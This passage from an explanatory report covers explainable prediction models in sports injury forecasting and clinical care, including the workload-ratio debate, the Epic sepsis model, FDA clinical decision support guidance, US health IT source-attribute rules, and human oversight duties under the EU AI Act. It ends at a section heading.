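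A useful message to the coach would therefore separate the forecast, the reasons and the advice. A message based on the invented model might read: "Of 100 players with an alert like this, about 14 get a non-contact injury within a week, compared with 2 in 100 across the squad. His running distance and poor sleep raised the score. We don't know whether resting him would prevent an injury." The coach should also know that the model misses one injury in five, whether anyone has tested it at this club, and whether any tracker data are missing. If the player is already injured, a doctor's judgement about his return matters more than this score.

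### The disputed workload ratio

The acute-to-chronic workload ratio can be understood without explanation software. It is a player's average load over roughly the last week divided by the average over roughly the last four weeks, so a high value means a sudden increase in load. Rossi and colleagues cite a study of cricket fast bowlers by Hulin and colleagues, in which a ratio above 2 was associated with two to four times the injury risk.

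When Rossi and colleagues used the ratio to forecast football injuries, their best version caught 91% of injuries but also flagged 57% of sessions that weren't followed by one. Only 4% of its alerts were right, compared with 2% for flagging everybody. This doesn't contradict the cricket result, because tripling a 2% risk gives only 6%. A measure can really be associated with injury and still be wrong about nearly every player it flags.

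A player who runs 30 kilometres every week has a ratio of 1. If he takes a week off and then returns to 30, his four-week average is 22.5 and his ratio rises to 1.33. Resting a player because of a high ratio can therefore cause another high ratio when he resumes normal training. The ratio also does not reflect total distance, since a player who goes from 15 to 20 kilometres a week gets the same value as one who goes from 30 to 40.

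Findings differ on whether the ratio adds anything to a larger model. The Italian researchers gave their program 12 versions of it, and none was among the three inputs left at the end of the season. In the Barcelona study, accumulated distance was the strongest predictor, although the ratio was also available. But *Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Sport Performance and Health Monitoring* describes a study by Haller and colleagues of elite youth footballers, in which the ratio for high-speed running was a key predictor, along with sleep quality and jump height. The ratio is simple enough for a coach to calculate on paper, but that doesn't establish whether the coach should act on it.

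### A red card for black boxes

*Black Box Prediction Methods in Sports Medicine Deserve a Red Card* (Bullock, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) objected to the growing use of opaque and proprietary models for athletes. Berndsen and McHugh replied to four of its claims in *Comment on "Black Box Prediction Methods in Sports Medicine"* (2022): that machine-learning models are black boxes, that they cannot use existing evidence, that they don't show which intervention to make or how large it should be, and that they need robust validation. Berndsen and McHugh both worked for Kitman Labs, a company with a commercial interest in the debate.

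In their reply, Berndsen and McHugh agreed that models without enough interpretability are not useful for sports injuries, and that an opaque model with low predictive power has no value. But they pointed out that machine learning includes readable methods, such as decision trees and explainable boosting machines, the latter from the same family as the additive pneumonia model. They added that researchers can use existing evidence when choosing the inputs. They are right on both points, and the Italian decision tree is a good example.

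Their defence of opaque models is weaker. They wrote that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, let people understand the inner workings of complex models. These methods only estimate how inputs relate to outputs, and they don't establish whether the relationship is causal.

Berndsen and McHugh pointed to recommender systems, the software that suggests films, as a way to choose interventions. Researchers had already used such systems to advise marathon runners on training and pacing, but Berndsen and McHugh acknowledged that no complete medical version existed. A system that recommends a specific reduction in training addresses the complaint that models give no advice, but someone still has to test whether the advice prevents injuries.

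The two sides disagree most sharply about validation. Both want it, but Berndsen and McHugh think a global injury model is practically impossible because clubs train differently. They give the example of a club whose hamstring programme is so good that its model links previous hamstring injuries with *lower* risk. They see no problem with this as long as the model is useful at that club.

This pattern resembles the asthma one. A new coach who misread it might cancel the hamstring programme, or the physiotherapist who runs the programme might leave. A local model therefore needs someone who understands why its patterns hold, and regular checks that they still do.

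A model for one club also has few injuries to learn from. It doesn't need to work at other clubs, but it still needs to be tested on that club's later seasons. Berndsen and McHugh concluded that the red card should have been "a yellow at worst". That seems fair to machine learning as a method, but too lenient towards any product whose seller can't show such a test.

### What the reviews found

Researchers now commonly explain their injury-risk models' predictions but rarely test the models on new teams. *Machine Learning Applications in Non-Contact Lower Limb Sports Injury Prediction* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies published up to January 2025 and found that 87% addressed interpretability. All 15 used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. This can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but not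 whether it will work with another club's coaches, players and trackers. The review rated only four of the studies at low risk of bias.

Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions. Yuan and colleagues report that those published between 2021 and 2025, including one by Leckey and colleagues in 2025, found small samples, inconsistent definitions of injury and too little external validation. *Comment on*, a 2024 letter about the 2022 review of football models, warns that without external validation nobody can know whether such models will help at other clubs.

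The largest of the 2026 reviews, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in sports medicine*, covers 97 studies from a February 2026 search. Most relied on past records and internal validation, and few reported whether their predicted probabilities matched actual injury rates. The Barcelona study is therefore unusual in checking calibration and testing on a new season. In *Can Field-Based Screening Predict ACL Injury Risk in Women Footballers?*, Lima, Collings and colleagues (2026) externally tested an existing model for ACL (knee ligament) tears on a new group of 320 players. They noted that no such model had previously been tested this way in women.

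Reported accuracy varies widely. *Machine learning applications in sport* cites an earlier review in which AUCs ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. High scores can also be an artefact of constructing the outcome from the predictors, a practice that *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* warns about. If researchers label every player above a certain training load as "high risk" and then give the model the training load, it can score almost perfectly without predicting any injuries. A SHAP chart would correctly show load as the most important input, which would make the result look more credible.

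### The school football study

*Explainable AI Injury Prediction Enhances Outcomes* (Tang, Ye and Wei, 2025) seems to offer a comparison that the reviews lack, between people who trained with explainable predictions and people who trained without them. It reports on 195 pupils at a Chinese junior high school. *Effect of a sports-medicine–guided football program on physical fitness in adolescents* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment, with the same number of pupils and matching starting measurements.

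For ten weeks, 98 pupils followed a special football course and 97 had ordinary physical education. The football group improved more in lung capacity, estimated aerobic fitness, sprinting and jumping. But their course also included a standard warm-up, regular football sessions and lessons on injury prevention, while the other pupils did calisthenics, running and various ball games. Any of these differences could explain the results, and regular football is a more obvious cause of better fitness than a SHAP explanation.

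The school's administrators assigned whole classes to the two programmes instead of randomly assigning pupils, so differences between teachers or classes could have affected the results. The boys on the football course also began with an average lung capacity of 2,485 millilitres, compared with 2,132 for the other boys, although the researchers report no significant difference between the groups at the start.

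The model was built from a public dataset of 1,301 player-season records from adult football and, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, had not been validated for adolescents. They also report that no pupil was injured during the ten weeks, so the experiment could not show that the predictions prevented injuries. According to the 2025 abstract, prevention remains unproven, despite its title. To isolate the effect of the explanations, a study would need to give both groups the same course and the same risk scores, but show the reasons to only one group's teachers.

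### The missing trial with coaches

No trial appears to have tested whether coaches make better decisions with explanations than without them. The review of 97 studies found only one that attempted an intervention to prevent injuries.

A trial that measured injuries would have to be large. If each club has 20 injuries per 1,000 player-weeks, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 18 clubs in each group for a full season, under standard statistical assumptions. Players at the same club share coaches and pitches, so the number needed would be higher. Any effect of explanations alone would probably be smaller than 20%, so detecting it would take even more clubs.

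Researchers could begin with a much cheaper experiment, like those in which doctors read X-rays. They could show coaches the records of real players, giving some coaches only a risk score and others the score with its reasons. Some of the alerts would come from a faulty tracker. The experiment would show whether explanations help coaches spot a bad alert, but not whether resting players after the other alerts keeps them fit.

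## The FDA's independent-review test and the sepsis alert

In the United States, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device. Its developer may have to notify the FDA before selling it, follow quality rules and report cases where it harms patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to show doctors that basis. But in the FDA's view, neither sepsis alerts nor software that advises coaches qualifies.

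### The four criteria

The agency explains how it reads the Act in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. It replaced a version of 6 January, and the only listed change is a minor correction that deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer can take another approach that satisfies the law. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

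1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
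4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The X-ray models in the Michigan experiments analyse images, so they would fail the first criterion however well their developers explained them. The FDA judges each function separately, so one hospital record system can contain both exempt functions and devices.

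The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to do. Developers don't have to prove that doctors review the basis for its recommendations in practice. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, but it doesn't ask all of them to measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice.

### What a developer should show

The FDA recommends including four kinds of information in the software or its labelling to meet the fourth criterion. It illustrates them with software for end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys have almost stopped working. This software takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and lists treatment options based on practice guidelines.

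| What the FDA recommends showing | What the kidney software shows |
|---|---|
| Intended use, intended professional user and patient population | All three, for a decision that isn't urgent and a user with the time and training to understand the guidelines |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be | The inputs taken from the record, with data-quality requirements |
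| A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm | That account, the guidelines it follows, and the clinical studies behind them |
| Information about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data | How the patient's details match the guideline criteria for each option, and whether any expected input was missing |

The third row is the broadest. A developer should summarise the general method, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or AI. It should also describe the data well enough for doctors to judge whether it represents their own patients, and report the validation results, including any groups in which the algorithm is untested or its performance varies widely. The FDA wants the most useful information to come first, with more detail available on request, so that the user isn't overloaded.

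Suppose the software is advising on a 71-year-old woman. It lists haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine, and peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as the filter. Beside each option it shows the guideline criteria she meets and the test results it used. It warns that it found no surgical history in her record. Her kidney specialist knows that she has had several abdominal operations, and that scarring can make peritoneal dialysis difficult. The specialist can reject that option without seeing the program's code, because the software has shown which criteria it applied and what information it lacked.

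### Documents without access to the model

Everything in the table is documentation or patient context. The FDA asks for the same kind of background information whether the software is simple or complex, proprietary or not, so a developer can keep its code and model weights secret.

The FDA comes closest to asking about the model's workings in an example of software that fails the test. The software reads a patient's record and her latest mammogram report and suggests follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and has stated its purpose, users and patient population. The FDA still classes it as a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The doctor also can't tell whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density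 and ethnicity.

A developer could presumably answer the last objection with a SHAP chart or another post-hoc explanation. The FDA doesn't say how to check that such a list of variables is faithful to the model, so under this test a plausible but unfaithful explanation might look as good as a faithful one.

The information the FDA recommends seems sufficient for software that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can read the guideline, compare it with the patient and reach their own answer. When a model has learned patterns from data, the doctor can check its inputs and validation record but can't redo its reasoning. Even a good description of the pneumonia models' data and testing would not have revealed the asthma problem. A display showing that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk could have, if the doctor stopped to question it. The information about the individual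 patient is therefore the most valuable part of the FDA's list. But the X-ray experiments suggest that many clinicians will follow wrong advice even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

The developer also makes the first judgement about whether its product qualifies. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns companies that the more their software is a "black box" to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device. This gives developers a reason to be open, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the FDA has examined an exempt product.

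Language models are a harder case because the FDA doesn't explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. A chatbot can present a citation and a chain of reasoning for every answer, but the FDA hasn't said whether those would count as the basis for the answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, notes the lack of explanation but also calls the guidance silent on AI. That is slightly too strong, since the FDA names AI and machine-learning techniques among the methods a developer might have to describe.

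### Why urgent advice remains a device

The FDA gives two examples that differ only in the period the prediction covers. In the first, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart strain. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for this software. In the second, the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, which makes it a device that the FDA intends to regulate.

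The second version could use the same inputs and be just as easy to read. The FDA is concerned that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information. A doctor with a patient whose ten-year risk is high can look up the studies, repeat the blood pressure reading and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the software warns of a heart attack tonight, the doctor may have to act before reviewing the basis for the warning.

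Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), also by a law firm, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace conference. The citation is weak, but the experiments with doctors are better evidence that automation bias exists in medicine. They give less support to the line the FDA draws. Clinicians in the Michigan study followed biased models while answering an online survey, with no patient deteriorating in front of them. More time may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent review, so the same concern applies to some software the FDA exempts.

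The FDA also hasn't defined "time-critical", as Covington notes. Cooley summarises the rule as covering advice that needs an immediate response, for example within 24 hours, but the FDA's example concerns when the cardiovascular event would happen, not how long the doctor has to decide. The FDA accepts software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical without specifying a period. A developer whose model forecasts the next week would have to guess whether it counts as time-critical.

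### One recommendation instead of a list

The biggest change from the FDA's 2022 guidance concerns software that recommends a single option. In 2022 the agency read the third criterion as requiring a list, so it treated software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment as a device. According to Covington, this caused trouble when only one option was clinically appropriate, because developers seemed to need to add others. Critics also thought the FDA was reading too much into the plural "recommendations" in the Act. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the law.

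The FDA has kept its reading of the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Cooley describes such software as capable of being "non-device", but this enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption because the FDA can change its policy by issuing new guidance, whereas only Congress can change the Act.

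The case for the change is strong when a guideline points to one treatment. Adding two poor options to the screen would waste the doctor's time and might lead to a bad choice. But the software decides that the alternatives are inappropriate before the doctor sees anything, and the doctor needs to review that decision too. A list of options at least reminds a tired doctor that other diagnoses exist.

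Covington points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The nearest thing to a standard is an example in which software may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The surgical patient's mild fever two days after a bowel operation has several likely causes, so software that offered only "sepsis" would not meet that condition.

In another FDA example, software recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA doesn't mention allergies among those inputs. If a real product left them out, a doctor treating the man with the penicillin allergy would need to notice, and could do so only if the software listed its inputs. Single recommendations would be safer if developers also had to show which alternatives the software rejected and why, but the FDA doesn't ask for this.

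The agency also loosened its position on risk scores. It no longer treats a score as sufficient reason to regulate software, according to Cooley, and several of its new examples involve scores. Its treatment of urgent advice changed mainly in form, with the objection moved from the third criterion to the fourth. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the FDA to make changes of this size without first seeking public comment. Doctors and patients therefore had no formal chance to object to single recommendations before the policy took effect.

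### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In the best-known independent test, University of Michigan researchers found in 2021 that the model had an AUC of only 0.63 and missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. For results elsewhere, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

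This first version was a form of logistic regression, so it was interpretable, but that didn't make it accurate. One suspected problem was that it used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the infection. Anyone who saw a list of the inputs could have questioned that one without seeing the weights.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it much harder to interpret, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory values, medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The doctor on the surgical ward wanted to know whether the system took account of the operation, and this version may do so. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were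 using version 2, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. In each system, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
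|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Version 2 was less readable, but Epic had also addressed known faults in version 1 and allowed local adjustment, so the comparison doesn't show that version 1 was less accurate because it was more readable.

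The comparison may favor version 2 because it was sending live alerts while version 1 ran silently. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help a patient with failing organs meet that definition. Any such effect was probably small, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after hospitals introduced version 2.

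The last row of the table matters more to a hospital. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and left out patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases, so an alert that caught 60% of the rest would have caught about 42% of all cases.

In practice, the model also performs worse than the table suggests, because it calculates a new score every 15 minutes and a patient can have a high score for days. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of high scores came within four hours before sepsis. A doctor who responded to every high score would have to evaluate 24 to 69 of them to find one that preceded sepsis by less than four hours. The researchers recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients and silence repeat alerts.

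### Where a sepsis alert falls

The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and notifies a professional. Such software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive, and the fourth because it supports a time-critical decision. Some sepsis software may also fail the first criterion, since the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. The FDA doesn't name Epic or rule on its product.

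Better documentation can't exempt a sepsis alert from device regulation, because it doesn't give the doctor more time to review the alert. That is a sensible reason for stricter regulation. But the independent-review test, the fourth criterion, is a condition for avoiding device rules, and the guidance doesn't cover what regulated devices must disclose. Oddly, the test therefore doesn't entitle doctors to see the basis for the most urgent alerts.

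### Source attributes and their removal

A separate federal rule, known as HTI-1, addressed part of that gap. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for electronic health records, completed the rule in late 2023. It required developers of certified records to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they included. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified records to take part in a Medicare payment programme, and 99% of hospitals had them in 2024.

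The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 attributes and calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. The attributes described how the developer had built, validated and maintained the tool. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, lists several, including the tool's developer, funding source, output, intended use, uses to avoid, and training and test data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to make the attributes available in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

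ONC proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 and did so in its final rule, HTI-5, which appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule removes every source-attribute requirement, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC gave up many of its other plans after public comment, removing 14 of the programme's 60 criteria rather than the 34 it had proposed.

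ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that for the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. Those developers had an interest in the outcome, but their claim is believable, because a junior doctor with an hour to treat a patient is unlikely to open a description of training data.

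Hospitals have more use for the disclosed information when they choose a product or set an alert threshold. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to do more of the vetting themselves, according to lawyers at Holland & Knight in The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). A large hospital system may be able to pay for that vetting and demand the same information in its contract, but a small rural hospital has less money and bargaining power.

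The Epic results also show the limits of such a label. Epic's own tests of version 2 produced AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, close to what the independent researchers found. Those figures would have given a hospital an accurate description of the model, but the hospital would have needed its own data to decide whether to set its alert threshold at 14 or 37.

Developers can choose to keep publishing source attributes. The National Law Review advises them to check which obligations they still have under contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law. States can also impose duties on the clinics that use the software. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, possibly HTI-6, its next planned proposal.

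### Coaches and wearables

None of these rules gives a football coach a right to see why a dashboard has flagged a player. The exemption for decision support covers only software for health professionals. The FDA defines them as people licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care, including physicians, nurses and physical therapists. This definition covers the club doctor but not a coach.

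Software that advises people who aren't health professionals about a disease or condition can therefore face stricter rules. The FDA states that software is a device if it gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers. The FDA doesn't discuss coaches, but software that told a coach how to treat an injured hamstring couldn't use the exemption either.

Most training software can avoid the question by making no medical claim. The FDA says activity monitors are not medical devices if they are not specifically intended or marketed for a medical purpose. The Cures Act separately excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the treatment of physical products such as wristbands depends partly on the FDA's enforcement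 discretion.

The FDA's *General Wellness* guidance (6 January 2026) covers low-risk products used only for general wellness. Permitted claims include tracking exercise, improving endurance and monitoring the frequency or impact of collisions. One example product is a wristband that uses sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess activity and recovery. Another is a wearable, advertised to elite athletes, that estimates lactate, haemoglobin and electrolyte balance. The FDA accepts both as wellness products if the developer has validated the measurements and makes no medical claims.

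A product loses this status if it refers to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or if its alerts recommend medical action. It may suggest that a user see a health professional, but it can't name a condition or call a reading abnormal. A collision monitor may therefore report a hard impact but not signs of concussion, which would be a medical claim.

Injury-risk scores don't fit clearly into these categories. The FDA allows some wellness claims about reducing the risk of chronic diseases, such as heart disease and type 2 diabetes, but a torn hamstring isn't a chronic disease. Neither guidance document includes an example of software that predicts sports injuries. A vendor that promises to prevent hamstring tears is taking a legal risk. If it calls the same number a "readiness score" and advises lighter training, it can argue much more convincingly that the product is for fitness.

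Changing the name would also remove information the coach needs. Under the FDA's wellness policy, a product's values should be validated if they imitate clinical measurements such as blood pressure. A readiness score of 62 out of 100 doesn't imitate one, so that condition doesn't apply. The vendor doesn't have to state how often players with that score get injured, or whether anyone has tested the score at another club. The FDA warns that including a product in the policy doesn't show that it is safe or effective.

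One of the agency's medical examples, software that uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with COPD to suggest follow-up options to a professional, would make a good model for a coaching dashboard. The software explains how it collects the step counts, compares the patient with similar people, and warns about days with missing data or unusually variable readings. A similar warning would tell the coach that the midfielder's score may be wrong because he wore a different tracker with his national team. The FDA recommends this warning only for the medical software, so a club that wants one for its coach has to require it in the contract.

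## Human oversight under the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* explain that the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four categories of risk. The Act bans a few practices and allows "high-risk" systems only if their developers and the organisations that use them meet a long list of duties. Most AI that helps doctors diagnose disease is high-risk. In the United States, software can be exempt from device rules if doctors can review the basis of its advice, but the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible and the hospital to assign someone to do it. For medical devices, these duties start on 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set that date in July 2026.

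### From the developer to the hospital

Suppose a company makes software that marks possible lung cancers on CT scans, and a hospital buys it for its radiologists. The Act calls the company the provider and the hospital the deployer.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires this for software that informs a diagnosis, so the CT software is high-risk, even if a radiologist signs every report. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency. That might exempt a program that schedules the scanner, but not the CT software, which is itself a medical device.

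The hospital's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, and most of the company's are in Articles 9 to 21.

| Subject | The company must | The hospital must |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the software to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Make the output possible to interpret and supply clear instructions | Use the software according to the instructions |
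| Oversight | Build in oversight measures, or specify measures for the hospital | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
| Input data | State what data the software needs | Check that the data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Problems | Monitor the software after sale and correct faults | Report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if following the instructions may create a risk |

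Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the software in use. For a medical device, it doesn't list what each entry must contain, so the company has some freedom to decide whether the log shows that a radiologist dismissed a mark. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for cancer, because a patient whose tumour the software missed might not get a diagnosis for a year, and by then the hospital could have deleted the record. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which supports keeping these logs much longer, and national law may require it.

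*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the company to make the software "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions must cover the software's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These rules do not require an interpretable model. The company can sell a neural network with a heat map, or possibly without one if radiologists can make sense of the marks in another way. The information goes to the hospital, so a radiologist will see it only if someone includes it in the training or displays it on the screen.

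### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the software must enable its overseers to do. The radiologist at the hospital must be able to:

- understand what the software can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly, for example by marking every old tuberculosis scar;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the marks correctly;
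- decide not to use the software, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For software that only gives advice, the last two are technically easy, since the radiologist can ignore a mark or close the program. Knowing when to do so is much harder. If the software misses a tumour, there is no mark to override, and the radiologist can only catch it by reading the scan properly. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to do that before looking at the software's marks.

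Article 14 requires the company to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but not to help them resist it. Awareness would be some improvement, as most clinicians in the 2023 Michigan experiment didn't know that AI could be systematically biased. But wrong advice still lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a company to measure how often doctors catch the software's mistakes. A regulator could read that requirement into the article's first paragraph, which requires a design that people can oversee "effectively". It is hard to call oversight effective if most radiologists accept wrong marks in a realistic test.

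Article 26 also leaves a gap in the hospital's duty, because it mentions competence, training, authority and support but not time, and it leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff. "Support" could reasonably include a manageable number of scans per shift. But a hospital that reads the word narrowly could assign a well-trained radiologist who has the power to overrule the software and no time to consider whether to do so.

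A weaker training duty already applies to AI systems at every risk level. Article 4 originally required companies and hospitals to do their best to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Union changed this partly to reduce the burden on small firms. Article 26 will matter more for the radiologist because it sets a stricter requirement that the people assigned to oversight have the necessary competence.

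### Dates and older products

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for medical devices. The Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its June vote, presents the changes as keeping the law's main provisions.

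Many products will be exempt from the duties for longer. If the company lawfully sells its first copy of the CT software in spring 2028, it can still sell the same model in 2031 without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption covers "operators", including the hospital, so the hospital wouldn't have to assign an overseer under Article 26 either. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. This deadline may apply to public hospitals, depending on how regulators and courts interpret "public authorities".

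The exemption spares companies from redesigning products already in use, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products. Epic's second sepsis model did better than its first in all four American health systems that tested both. Under the EU rule, a developer in the same position could avoid new duties by continuing to sell the first version.

### How the rules for medical devices may change again

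The Omnibus gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to decide where the AI Act duplicates other product laws. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for medical devices where device law protects people at least as well. These include the rules on logging, information and oversight, but not Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duties under it. The Medical Device Regulation has rules on usability and instructions, but none of them mentions automation bias, so it is hard to see how the Commission could treat Article 14's provision on automation bias as a duplicate.

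A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could change much more by revising the device regulations themselves. By mid-2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were considering it. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the proposal would move some software into a lower risk class. Software that fell into the lowest class would generally no longer need an outside assessment, so it would no longer be high-risk as a medical device under the AI Act. The duty of human oversight in Article 14 could then cease to apply to that software, even if the article itself stayed the same.

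The December proposal would also have moved medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus made this move for machinery but gave medical devices only the more limited mechanism. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The list of articles it must reflect includes Article 14 but not Article 26. If lawmakers later treated medical devices the same way, the CT software would still need a design that allows oversight, but the AI Act might no longer require the hospital to assign a competent person to carry it out.

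### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used AI to make a decision about them. The organisation must explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

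The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. The CT software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so a patient with a missed tumour can't use this right. Annex III does include a few health care systems, among them software that ranks patients in emergency care, so a patient whom such software placed too low in the queue might get an explanation.

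The same division applies to the duty to notify people. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when an Annex III system is used to make or help make decisions about them. The AI Act doesn't require the hospital to tell the patient that software read the scan, although national law on consent and medical records may.

Even for listed systems, the right to an explanation has limits. In an opinion piece on Article 86, AlgoSoc warns that operators may avoid owing an explanation by claiming one of the Act's exceptions for minor or preparatory tasks. The starting date is also uncertain. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, and an employer could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then.

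### A footballer with a high risk score

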